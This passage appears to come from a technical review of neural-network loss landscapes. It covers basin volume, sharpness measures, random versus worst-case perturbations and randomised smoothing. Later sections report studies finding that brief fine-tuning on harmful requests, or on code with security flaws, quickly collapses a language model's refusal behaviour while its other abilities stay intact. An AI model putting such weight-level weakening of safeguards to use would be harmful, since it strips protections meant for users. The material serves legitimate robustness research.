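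Radii measured in random directions are not enough to estimate a basin's volume. Scherlis and Belrose point out that the squared radius of an ellipsoid in a random direction is close to the harmonic mean of its squared axis radii, while its volume depends on their geometric mean. Suppose the ellipsoid has a million axes, half with radius 1 and half with radius 100. Its radius in a random direction is about 1.4, but a ball with the same volume has a radius of 10. Using 1.4 instead of 10 underestimates the volume by about 850,000 orders of magnitude.

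### Sharpness at a fixed distance

A radius is the distance at which the loss has risen by a given amount. Most sharpness measures fix the distance instead and record the rise. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, define an average-case and a worst-case version. In their simplest forms, for a given dataset, these are

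$$S_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\rho^2 I)}\, L(\theta+\delta) - L(\theta), \qquad S_{\max} = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L(\theta+\delta) - L(\theta)$$

For small $\rho$ at a minimum, the average rise is $\rho^2 \operatorname{tr} H/2$ and the worst rise is $\rho^2\lambda_{\max}/2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$. In the example, $\rho = 0.01$ gives an average rise of 0.05 and a worst rise of 0.005. The average is larger because its $\rho$ is the noise on each weight, so the whole change has a length of about $\rho\sqrt{d} = 10$. In the worst-case formula, $\rho$ is the length of the whole change, which is only 0.01.

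Training often stops before the gradient reaches zero. To first order, the remaining gradient doesn't affect the average rise, because a random step is as likely to go downhill as uphill. But it adds $\rho$ times its length to the worst-case rise, where $\rho$ is the radius. With a gradient of length 0.1 and a largest eigenvalue of 100, this term is larger than the curvature term at every radius below 0.002. A worst-case measurement at a very small radius therefore mostly reflects how far training is from finished.

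The last column of this table shows whether each measure withstands the layer rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used.

| Measure | What it describes | Unchanged by rescaling? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | loss rise for a tiny step in the sharpest direction | no |
| Hessian trace | average loss rise for tiny random noise | no |
| Average rise at a fixed radius | effect of random noise of that size | no |
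| Worst rise at a fixed radius | most damage any change of that size can do | no |
| Either rise, with changes scaled to each weight | effect of noise proportional to the weights | yes |
| Smallest trace over all rescalings | curvature of the flattest equivalent network | yes |
| Volume | how much of parameter space works about as well | only if the two layers have equally many parameters |
| Distance to a loss threshold | how far the weights can move in a given direction | only if the directions scale with the weights |

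### Making the measures independent of weight scale

Adaptive sharpness, the fifth entry in the table, multiplies the noise on each weight by the size of that weight. Like filter normalisation, this cancels any rescaling of the layers. The average-case version with $\rho = \sigma$ is the expected rise in loss from the multiplicative errors of an analog chip.

Adaptive sharpness has two weaknesses. First, it adds no noise to weights that are zero, although fixed-size noise would change them and might damage the network. Scaling the noise by the norm of a whole filter or layer avoids this. Second, the measure still depends on the scale of the logits, as Andriushchenko and colleagues note. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, multiplying its last layer by a large number pushes both the cross-entropy and the adaptive sharpness towards zero, yet the same proportional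 noise flips the same predictions. Dividing the logits by their standard deviation across classes before computing the loss removes this effect.

*Minimum sharpness*, the smallest trace over all rescalings, has a simple formula. For a network without biases whose $D$ layers have traces $t_1, \dots, t_D$, it is

$$D\,(t_1 t_2 \cdots t_D)^{1/D}$$

Two layers with traces of 900 and 100 have a total trace of 1,000. Multiplying the first layer's weights by $\sqrt{3}$ and dividing the second's by $\sqrt{3}$ makes both traces 300, which lowers the total to 600, the minimum possible under such rescaling. Relative sharpness, which multiplies a layer's trace by the squared norm of its weights, is also unchanged by this rescaling.

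Even measures that are unaffected by rescaling can disagree about which of two networks is flatter, so comparisons should be reported with the measure used. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, its average-case sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and its worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. A model with coefficients $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ has an average-case sharpness of 4 and a worst-case sharpness of 1, while both are 2 for $(2, 0, 0, 0)$. The first model is therefore sharper in the average case but flatter in the worst case. Among 200 trained models of this kind, one type of sharpness could rise as the other fell.

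### Estimating the volume without the Hessian

The Hessian of a large network is too big to store, and the quadratic formula fails far from the minimum. Volume estimates therefore usually measure the basin's edge directly:

1. Draw a random direction.
2. Search along it for the distance $r$ at which the loss reaches the threshold.
3. Repeat for many directions, average $r^d$, and multiply by the volume of a ball of radius 1.

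This covers only the part of the basin that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without leaving it.

The power $d$ makes the average very unstable. With a million parameters, a direction with radius 1.01 counts $10^{4{,}321}$ times as much as one with radius 1, so the longest distance in the sample practically determines the result. A sample almost never includes the rare directions that contribute most to the true volume, so the estimate is nearly always too low, by an unknown amount. Scherlis and Belrose show that the chance of overestimating the volume by at least $m$ orders of magnitude is at most $10^{-m}$.

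Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the oversampling. The optimiser Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, which indicates the flat directions without extra computation. Using these averages raised the estimates for an image classifier and a language model well above those from unweighted sampling. Surprisingly, on a small test network the full Hessian barely helped, while its diagonal alone worked much better. They have no firm explanation for this, and they say it remains unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

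They also used a different neighbourhood, containing the weight settings whose output probabilities differ from the original network's by at most 0.01 nats on average, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To avoid infinite volumes, they estimated the probability that weights drawn from the network's initialisation distribution would fall in this neighbourhood. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate was one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, or about 12 decimal digits per parameter. This figure depends both on the neighbourhood's width and on how far training has moved the weights from typical starting values.

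The estimated volume of Pythia's neighbourhood shrank throughout training. Scherlis and Belrose also compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with one they had trained to fit its training data but do badly on a separate set of images. The second network had the larger volume until about 30,000 training steps, but the smaller one by the end of training.

Varying the threshold $T$ tested the quadratic approximation, which predicts that volume grows as $T^{d/2}$. The estimates for the CIFAR-10 classifier roughly followed this rule from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$ nats, and those for Pythia showed the same trend. The approximation therefore seems to hold for small changes in output along the sampled directions, though the loss can depart from it quickly along the gradient.

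### How basin size changes with the amount of data

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) used distances to a threshold to study how the amount of training data affects basin size. The main tasks were MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, the swiss roll (classifying points arranged in a spiral) and arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to zero after 96. The networks were mostly small and fully connected.

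For each network they drew 500 random directions and scaled the entries to the norms of the layers or filters. They moved the weights along each direction until the training loss reached 0.1, or 0.01 for modular arithmetic, where losses are much lower. They then combined the distances into a volume. Computing one volume took about 50,000 passes over the data.

Fan and colleagues trained one network on a small subset of the data and others on larger sets that included this subset. They then measured each network's basin using the loss on the small subset alone, which all the networks had fitted.

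The network trained only on the subset had the largest basin and the worst test accuracy. When the subset was 60 MNIST images, its accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for the network trained on all 60,000. Random changes could move its weights further than those of networks trained on more data before the loss on those 60 images reached the threshold. This held for the average, shortest and longest distances, and at different thresholds.

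On MNIST and CIFAR-10, at every subset size, the network trained on exactly that much data had a larger basin than networks trained on more. On the swiss roll and modular arithmetic, networks trained on more data sometimes had the larger basins at larger subset sizes. The differences at those sizes were no bigger than those between random seeds.

Basins also shrank as the training set grew. In the image tasks, the longest measured distance was roughly proportional to $D^{\alpha}$, where $D$ is the number of training examples. The exponent $\alpha$ was −0.18 for the fully connected MNIST network and −0.34 for the CIFAR-10 one, so a thousandfold increase in data reduces the distance to 28% on MNIST and to 10% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST network has about 235,000 parameters, so a reduction to 28% in every direction shrinks the volume by about 129,000 orders of magnitude. Very large differences in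 volume can therefore correspond to modest differences in how much noise a network tolerates.

More data can widen a basin instead of shrinking it, because the loss is an average and adding examples that the network handles easily can lower it. Fan and colleagues produced this effect with a training set in which some classes were much more common than others.

### When the threshold changes the answer

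For MNIST and CIFAR-10, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 preserved the order of the basins but changed how fast they shrank with more data. The MNIST exponent went from −0.18 to −0.26, so a thousandfold increase in data reduces the distance to 16% of its original value instead of 28%. With the threshold at 0.1, leaving out the scaling by layer norms changed the exponent to −0.09. On the swiss roll with 20 examples, the choice of threshold could change which of two basins looked larger.

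One reason is that these thresholds apply to the loss itself, not to its rise. Compare a network with a training loss of 0.009 to one with zero loss and the same curvature. Under the quadratic approximation, the first network's radius is 95% as large at a threshold of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.01, its loss can rise only a tenth as far as the other's, and its radius is 32% as large. A network with lower curvature but a higher starting loss can therefore have the larger basin at one threshold and the smaller basin at another. Part of the advantage of networks trained on few examples may also come from fitting those examples with larger margins, which lowers the starting loss.

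These results also show why a wide basin is not always a sign of a good network. When Fan and colleagues trained networks on little data, the networks tolerated larger weight changes on the few examples they had seen but misclassified many new inputs even without noise. When the amount of data stayed the same, wider basins usually went with better test accuracy. Smaller batches produced both, as did sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that reduces the worst loss within a small neighbourhood of the weights. Adding wrongly labelled examples shrank the basin more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones.

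Modular arithmetic was an exception with a fixed dataset. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed, but the basin shrank steadily while test accuracy rose sharply, a delayed improvement called grokking.

### Measuring volume at every distance

A single threshold gives one radius per direction but doesn't describe how the loss changes on either side of that radius. Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, instead estimated how much low-loss volume remains at each distance from the trained weights. At a given distance, they averaged $e^{-100L}$ over all directions, where $L$ is the loss plus a small penalty on weight size, then took the logarithm and divided by the number of parameters. Low-loss directions dominate this average even if they are rare, so it can differ greatly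 from the value in a typical random direction. Because uniform sampling would miss these directions, the method starts with many random points and gradually shifts them towards lower loss. In a simple model with a known theoretical answer, the estimates approached that answer as the number of weights grew from 40 to 320.

Bae and Jeong used networks with about 2,500 parameters and datasets of 512 points in two classes. In some datasets each class formed large patches, and in others the two classes were thoroughly mixed. The volume fell much more steeply near the trained weights when the labels were mixed. Further out, it fell slowly and at nearly the same rate for all datasets, but the networks still differed in accuracy. When the typical weight change was 1, the low-loss settings had a training accuracy of 60% for the most mixed labels and about 93% for the least mixed.

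They found the same pattern with MNIST images when they flipped some of the labels at random. With fully random labels, the volume first fell sharply and then rose again over an intermediate range of distances. Such a basin has no single width, and the part that matters depends on the size of the noise. A measurement close to the trained weights may therefore be of little use for predicting the effect of coarse rounding.

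### Local curvature and larger-scale structure

Beyond the basin's edge, there may be a high loss barrier or another low-loss region. In *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues trained thousands of networks and compared the Hessian with mode connectivity. They measured connectivity by searching for a curved, low-loss path between two separately trained networks. Some groups of networks had almost the same largest Hessian eigenvalue but different test accuracy, and only the less accurate networks had barriers between them.

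*Landscaper* measures larger-scale structure around a single network. It computes the loss on a grid spanned by the Hessian's top eigenvectors, then treats the loss surface as terrain slowly filling with water. A pool forms at each minimum, and two pools merge when the water reaches the saddle between them. The tool divides the height from each minimum to its saddle by the full range of losses on the grid, then multiplies the result by the share of grid points in that minimum's pool. The average over all minima is the saddle–minimum average distance (SMAD). A low SMAD means the pools are shallow or small, so the surface is smoother.

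Curvature and SMAD can move in opposite directions. In one training run of the language model BERT, the values at 20,000 and 40,000 steps were:

| Measure | 20,000 steps | 40,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest eigenvalue | 5.53 | 24.11 |
| Hessian trace | 534 | 5,413 |
| SMAD | 0.107 | 0.065 |

Under the quadratic approximation, the typical radius in a random direction shrank by a factor of 3.2 and the smallest radius by a factor of 2.1. Yet SMAD fell by 40%, which *Landscaper* interprets as a move into a steeper basin with fewer irregularities around it. This interpretation needs some caution because SMAD divides by the range of losses on the grid. Steeper walls can lower SMAD by increasing that range, even if every barrier keeps its height. The result also comes from one of five runs, on a grid of only 121 points.

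Small weight noise leaves the weights near where they started, so the curvature and the distance to the threshold matter most. A barrier elsewhere in the landscape matters only if the noise is large enough to carry the weights there. Rounding the weights can still harm a network on a smooth surface if the walls are steep.

Neither measure was consistently better at predicting accuracy. When *Landscaper* compared two types of network on ten properties of molecules, differences in the Hessian trace tracked differences in accuracy, but differences in SMAD did not. But ten of the 20 traces were negative, including one of −8,611. A negative trace means the loss curves downwards on average, so the weights are not at a minimum and the formula for the typical radius has no real solution. In another comparison, of six models that predict the outcome of chemical reactions, SMAD closely tracked the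 error on data from a different source.

The number of directions in a slice also affects whether basins look connected. In some of the reaction models, basins that looked separate in a three-dimensional slice belonged to one connected valley in a five-dimensional slice, because the path around the barrier ran through directions that the smaller slice left out. But each extra dimension multiplies the number of loss evaluations, and a five-dimensional grid with 11 points per axis needs 161,051 of them.

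## Why random noise does less harm than chosen perturbations

A basin can be hundreds of times wider in a typical direction than in its sharpest one. There is a similar gap between the effects of random and worst-case perturbations on a single prediction. For a flat decision boundary, a short calculation gives the exact size of this gap.

### Noise and a flat boundary

Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance $r$ from a correctly classified input. Let $n$ be the unit vector that points from the input straight toward the boundary. A change $v$ flips the prediction if it moves the input at least $r$ in that direction, which means $n \cdot v \ge r$. Movement parallel to the boundary, however large, does not change the prediction.

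Now let each coordinate of $v$ be an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation $\sigma$. The product $n \cdot v$ adds up these draws, weighted by the entries of $n$. Its variance is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared entries, which is 1. The movement towards the boundary is therefore a single Gaussian draw with standard deviation $\sigma$, and

$$P(\text{flip}) = P(n \cdot v \ge r) = \Phi(-r/\sigma)$$

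where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below $z$. The number of dimensions $d$ does not appear in the formula. It does affect the length of the noise vector, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ because $d$ squared draws add up to about $\sigma^2 d$.

If the decision boundary is at distance $r = 1$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma = 0.3$ in each of a million dimensions, the noise has length about 300 but flips the prediction only about 4 times in 10,000, whereas a worst-case perturbation needs only length 1 to flip it.

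| $\sigma$ | Length of the noise | Probability of a flip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 200 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.16 |

The same formula holds in parameter space, where $r$ is the parameter-space distance and $\sigma$ is the noise on each weight. In either space, if a network tolerates very long noise vectors, this shows only that the boundary is several times $\sigma$ away, which may still be very close compared with the length of the noise.

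With several rival classes, the probability that noise flips the prediction is at most the sum of the probabilities of crossing each boundary. The cat–dog–horse classifier has boundaries at distances 1 and 2. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ crosses the nearer one with probability 0.023 and the farther one with probability 0.00003, so the nearer boundary accounts for almost all the risk.

In the ordinary ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues examined, the decision boundary was about 0.07 from a CIFAR-10 image. Noise of 0.02 per pixel value has length 1.1 over the image's 3,072 values, about 16 times the distance to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, this noise still flips the prediction only about twice in 10,000 draws.

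### What curvature changes

A boundary that curves around the input gets closer as the input moves sideways. With curvature $\kappa$, a sideways move of length $s$ brings it closer by about $\kappa s^2/2$. Gaussian noise moves the input sideways by about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so

$$P(\text{flip}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r - \kappa\sigma^2 d/2}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average curvature over all directions parallel to the boundary, and it is negative if the boundary bends away from the input on average. The approximation works when the curvature is spread over many directions.

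In the million-dimensional example, if the boundary bends toward the input with a curvature of 0.00001, that of a sphere with radius 100,000, the effective distance falls from 1 to 0.55 and the probability of a flip rises from 0.04% to 3%. At a curvature of 0.000022, the probability reaches 50%. If the boundary instead bends away from the input with a curvature of 0.00001, the probability falls below one in a million. The nearest boundary point is 1 unit away in every case, so the length of the worst-case perturbation doesn't change.

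In the extreme case, the correct region is a ball of radius 1 centred on the input, and noise of length 300 almost always pushes the input out of it. High dimension therefore protects against random noise only if the boundary is nearly flat or bends away from the input on average.

### The 2016 analysis

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) developed the theory for non-linear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers*, where they asked how far one must travel along a random line before the label changes. If a flat boundary lies at distance $r$ in $d$ dimensions, a random unit vector has a component of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ towards it, so the distance along the line is about $\sqrt{d}\,r$. Half of all random lines cross the boundary within $1.5\sqrt{d}\,r$, but one in twenty crosses it only at about $16\sqrt{d}\,r$ or farther.

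They also studied a mixture of random and worst-case noise, which they called semi-random. Chance picks a subspace with $m$ dimensions, and an attacker then picks the most harmful direction within it. A random subspace contains about $m/d$ of the squared length of $n$, so the attacker needs a perturbation of length

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; r$$

If the attacker controls 1% of the dimensions, a perturbation of $10r$ is enough. In a photograph, this can still be too small to see. Fawzi and colleagues restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. The hidden message changed the predicted class while the image looked the same.

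For curved boundaries, they proved that the same scaling holds up to constant factors if $\kappa r$ is below a limit proportional to $m/d$. This condition is strict because $\kappa$ measures the curvature at the most sharply curved point of the boundary between two classes. With a single random direction, a million dimensions and $r = 1$, the curvature must be below $2 \times 10^{-7}$ everywhere. The condition applies separately to each pair of classes, because corners where several classes meet can be arbitrarily sharp.

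Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction by searching random subspaces for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, using 1,000 images per network. The table compares the average length of these perturbations with the prediction, with a value of 1 meaning exact agreement.

| Network and data | $m/d = 1/4$ | $m/d = 1/16$ | $m/d = 1/100$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
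| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

The agreement is very good, but even in the smallest subspaces used on ImageNet, the attacker could choose a direction within about 1,500 dimensions, so the table supports the scaling for semi-random noise more directly than for purely random noise. Fawzi and colleagues found $\kappa$ too difficult to compute for real networks. They inferred that it is small from this agreement and from two-dimensional cross-sections, in which the boundaries looked almost straight except where several classes met. Cross-sections can be misleading, however, because their shape depends on the directions chosen. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show several cross-sections for one network and one image, and the boundary is distant in a random plane but close and strongly curved in some chosen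 planes.

### Noise with a preferred direction

Real noise often has correlated coordinates. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the analysis to Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For a flat boundary, the movement towards it has variance $n^T \Sigma n$, so the flip probability becomes $\Phi(-r/\sqrt{n^T \Sigma n})$.

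This can remove the protection that high dimension provides. If the noise in the million-dimensional example still has a typical length of 300 but 1% of its total variance lies along $n$, the movement towards the boundary has a standard deviation of 30 instead of 0.3, and the prediction flips in 49% of draws. Random noise can therefore still do great harm if its structure aligns with a sensitive direction.

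Franceschi and colleagues also relaxed the curvature condition, requiring only that two parallel planes enclose the boundary within the range of the noise. If one plane is 10% closer than $r$ and the other 10% farther, the flip probability in the original example is between 1 and 14 in 10,000, compared with 4 in 10,000 for an exactly flat boundary. Small errors in the distance matter this much because the tail of a Gaussian falls steeply.

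The formula also gives the distance to a flat boundary from the error rate under noise. If 1% of noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph get the wrong label at $\sigma = 0.1$, the boundary must lie 0.23 away, although the noise has length 39. An occasional error under random noise therefore implies a nearby adversarial perturbation, at least when the boundary is flat. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argues from experiments and theory that adversarial examples and errors under random noise are two forms of the same phenomenon.

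### Boundary measurements from 2026

In November 2026, Paiton and colleagues published more detailed measurements of boundary distance and curvature. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found 50 short label-changing perturbations at right angles to one another. They compared an ordinary network with one trained on adversarially perturbed images, a method called adversarial training. The table shows accuracy after a step of a given length in the nearest direction and in the tenth.

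| Length of step | Ordinary, nearest | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, nearest | Adversarially trained, tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |

For the ordinary network, a step of 0.5 in any of the ten directions changes the label of every image. Adversarial training moves the boundary farther from the images and reduces the number of directions in which a step of a given size changes the label.

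These results imply that the boundary bends towards the image in many directions, unless the search missed the shortest paths by a wide margin. Every direction at right angles to the shortest path to a flat boundary runs parallel to that boundary. CIFAR-10 has nine rival classes, so if their boundaries were flat, the search could find at most nine mutually perpendicular directions that reach one.

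But curvature in a few dozen directions has little effect on random noise, which spreads over all 3,072 directions. Paiton and colleagues found both inward and outward curvature at every boundary point they examined. The curvature was much more extreme in the subspaces of short perturbations than in random subspaces. For the ordinary network, the average over all directions tended to be outward. By the formula for curved boundaries, an outward average makes random noise less harmful than it would be with a flat boundary, even if the boundary curves in an attacker's favor in some directions. This inference is uncertain because the curvature was measured close to the image, and noise may carry the input much farther. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter.

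Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random directions in increasingly large subspaces built from the perturbations they had found. As the number of dimensions increased, the distance to the boundary grew smoothly but more and more slowly. They conclude that the boundary stays close to the image throughout a large subspace.

This evidence has two weaknesses. In an $m$-dimensional subspace that contains the shortest path to a flat boundary, the typical distance grows as $\sqrt{m}\,r$, so its growth also slows as $m$ increases. The averages omit directions in which the boundary lies outside the valid range of pixel values. In some subspaces, this excluded up to 60% of the samples for the ordinary network and 40% for the adversarially trained one. The boundaries in those directions are probably distant, so the averages may be too low.

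The results differed little between the two architectures but much more between training methods, and they also varied by dataset. On MNIST, a step of length 2 in the nearest direction reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 1.8%, while a step of the same length in the tenth direction left it at 93.6%.

### Random and worst-case directions in language models

Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) made the most detailed comparison of random and worst-case changes in parameter space. They tested chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model on general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval) and refusal of harmful requests (AdvBench).

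For the random case, they drew a direction from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 per weight and multiplied it by a scale $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ is the noise on each weight. Every benchmark score stayed nearly constant up to some scale and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics and knowledge scores did not change at all up to $\alpha = 0.0015$. The coding score behaved as follows:

| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
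| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

Basin width varied by ability. The basin for coding was narrower than the basin for general knowledge in Llama and Qwen. The basin for safety was as wide as the one for general knowledge in both models, but much narrower in Mistral. Three models that handle both images and text also had basins, and the widest was for reading text in pictures.

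To test the worst case, Chen and colleagues used gradient steps to search for the most damaging vector of the same length as the random ones. All scores collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted, so the experiment sets only an upper limit on how far the weights can safely move in that direction.

A flat boundary would produce the same contrast between random and chosen perturbations. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion parameters, so random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight has a total length of about 260. If the boundary for a single decision is only 0.009 away, this noise crosses it about once in 740 draws. Tolerance of random noise is therefore weak evidence that the weights are far from a decision boundary in absolute terms.

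Fine-tuning, which continues training on new data, moves the weights in directions that are neither random nor designed to do maximum harm. Chen and colleagues plotted three such directions for Qwen2.5-7B, again rescaled to the length of the random vectors:

- The direction towards Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official fine-tuned version, gave a basin much like the random one.
- Fine-tuning for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers unlike the original training data, gave a narrower and sharper basin.
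- Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests gave a direction in which safety collapsed quickly while the other abilities remained intact.

They also compared training on code with hidden security flaws to training on safe code. Earlier work had found that training on such flawed code makes models misbehave on unrelated questions. The basin for safety was much narrower in the direction of the flawed code than in the direction of the safe code, while the basin for general knowledge was similarly wide in both. A change to the weights can therefore damage safety while leaving general knowledge intact.

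### Model size and training time

Chen and colleagues tested six Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had a smooth curve without a clear flat floor. The basins widened with model size, and the 32-billion-parameter model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's.

The flip formula doesn't predict this trend, because the number of parameters has no effect when $r$ and $\sigma$ are fixed. Larger models must be farther from the boundary or differ in some other way, such as curvature. But Chen and colleagues did not scale the noise to the weights, so differences in the models' weight sizes may explain part of the trend.

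The basin of a small GPT-2 model also widened gradually during training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradient steps, which tend to drift towards flatter regions. Scherlis and Belrose found that the neighbourhood of Pythia 31M shrank during training, but they measured volume, which can fall even as the radius in a random direction grows. Some evidence suggests that training for too long narrows the basin. Chen and colleagues cite concurrent work by Springer and colleagues (2025), which suggests that excessively pre-trained language models are hard to fine-tune because they tolerate weight noise poorly.

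### What share of random directions is safe?

A few random directions can show what share of all directions in a space with billions of dimensions has a given property, just as an opinion poll does for a population. They can't represent the space in every respect. If each of $n$ random directions either passes or fails, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound gives the smallest true share compatible with the number of passes at a chosen confidence level.

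Chen and colleagues applied this test to Qwen2.5-7B on the safety benchmark, with 100,000 samples. A direction passed if the score did not drop at all. At $\sigma = 0.01$, they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions pass. At $\sigma = 0.02$, this lower bound was 65%. With so many samples, the bound is only about a quarter of a percentage point below the observed share.

These noise levels are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The same model's coding score fell to zero at 0.006, and Chen and colleagues describe its safety score as constant only up to 0.001. They also give the noise level for a related result as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. Dividing the test's noise levels by ten would remove the conflict, but the paper doesn't make this correction.

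Even with the right noise levels, 100,000 random samples would almost certainly miss the few most dangerous directions.

### Does the scoring create the flat floor?

The flat floor appears when Chen and colleagues score answers as right or wrong but not when they use likelihoods, so it may only be an effect of thresholding.

A simple model shows how much thresholding can explain. Suppose an answer remains correct only if none of 100 token choices flips, and each choice has a flat boundary at distance $r$. If the choices flip independently, the share of answers that remain correct is $(1 - \Phi(-r/\sigma))^{100}$.

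| $\sigma$ | Share of answers still correct |
| --- | --- |
| $r/4$ | 99.7% |
| $r/3$ | 87% |
| $r/2$ | 10% |
| $r/1.5$ | 0.1% |

Doubling the noise from $r/3$ to $r/1.5$ makes nearly all the answers wrong. The coding score behaved similarly when the noise doubled from 0.003 to 0.006. A basin can therefore have a flat floor and steep walls even when the underlying likelihoods have no flat region. The model is crude because it treats the choices as independent, although the same weight noise affects every token.

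Chen and colleagues reply that thresholding does not fully explain the basin, because many token choices change inside it. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government database, then repeated the request with nine noisy copies of the weights. The model always picked the top-ranked token, so only the weight noise could alter the answer. The wording varied, and one copy offered advice on cybersecurity instead, but every copy refused. Chen and colleagues use the term semantic stability for cases like this, where the text changes but its meaning stays the same.

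This is good evidence against the version of the thresholding argument in which every token must stay the same. Thresholding could still contribute, because the safety score reduces a whole response to safe or unsafe, and noise can change many words without changing that verdict. Chen and colleagues suggest that the stability comes from flat minima and from low-loss paths between equivalent weight settings, but they leave this explanation to future work.

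### A guarantee from randomised smoothing

Chen and colleagues also turned tolerance of random noise into a guarantee against any weight change, including the worst one. They used randomised smoothing, a method that other researchers had developed for adversarial inputs. The smoothed model adds fresh Gaussian noise to its weights before answering. If its expected score is $p$ at the original weights, then after a weight change $\Delta\theta$ the expected score is at least

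$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\Delta\theta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is the flip formula in another form. For a single question, some region of weight settings gives the correct answer, and the noise lands in that region with probability $p$. Changing the weights by $\Delta\theta$ shifts the centre of the noise. Of all regions with the same $p$, the one that loses the most probability has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. That boundary is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original centre and $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\Delta\theta\|$ from the new one. Dividing the new distance by $\sigma$ and applying $\Phi$ gives the bound. The argument extends to average scores on a whole benchmark.

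For Qwen2.5-7B on the safety benchmark, Chen and colleagues use $\sigma = 0.003$ and $p = 0.9$. The guaranteed score falls to one half at

$$\|\Delta\theta\| = 0.003 \times 1.28 = 0.0038$$

The model tolerates noise of length 260, 68,000 times as long as the largest change the guarantee covers. This ratio is $\sqrt{d}/\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so the guarantee reflects none of the advantage that random noise has over worst-case changes.

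A higher score extends the guarantee very little. Even if all 100,000 samples in a test were successes, which would certify $p = 0.99995$ at the same confidence level, the guaranteed score would fall to one half at a distance of 0.012. Adding more noise would extend the guarantee in proportion, but only if the model's score did not drop. With $p = 0.9$, extending the guarantee to a distance of 3 would take about 800 times as much noise per weight.

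Actual fine-tuning moves the weights much farther than the guarantee reaches:

| Starting model | Change | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fine-tuning on Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | to Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | to a version trained on DeepSeek's outputs | 359 |

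Chen and colleagues put the size of the basin at 251, which is the length of the noise vector for exactly 7 billion parameters, and conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside it. The last distance in the table falls outside it. More importantly, length alone doesn't show whether a change is safe. The shortest move came from fine-tuning on harmful requests, and moving the weights in the direction of that kind of training quickly destroyed safety. A radius measured with random noise therefore applies only to changes that resemble random noise.

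The guarantee also covers only the smoothed model, which adds noise to its weights when in use, and not the original model without noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the guaranteed region is a loose lower bound. They also use a related argument to connect weight noise with changes to the input.

### Training with weight noise

Because both the guarantee and the random-noise basin improve with tolerance of noise, Chen and colleagues tried to increase it during training. At each step, their method

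1. adds Gaussian noise to the weights,
2. computes the gradient of the loss at the noisy weights,
3. uses this gradient to update the original weights.

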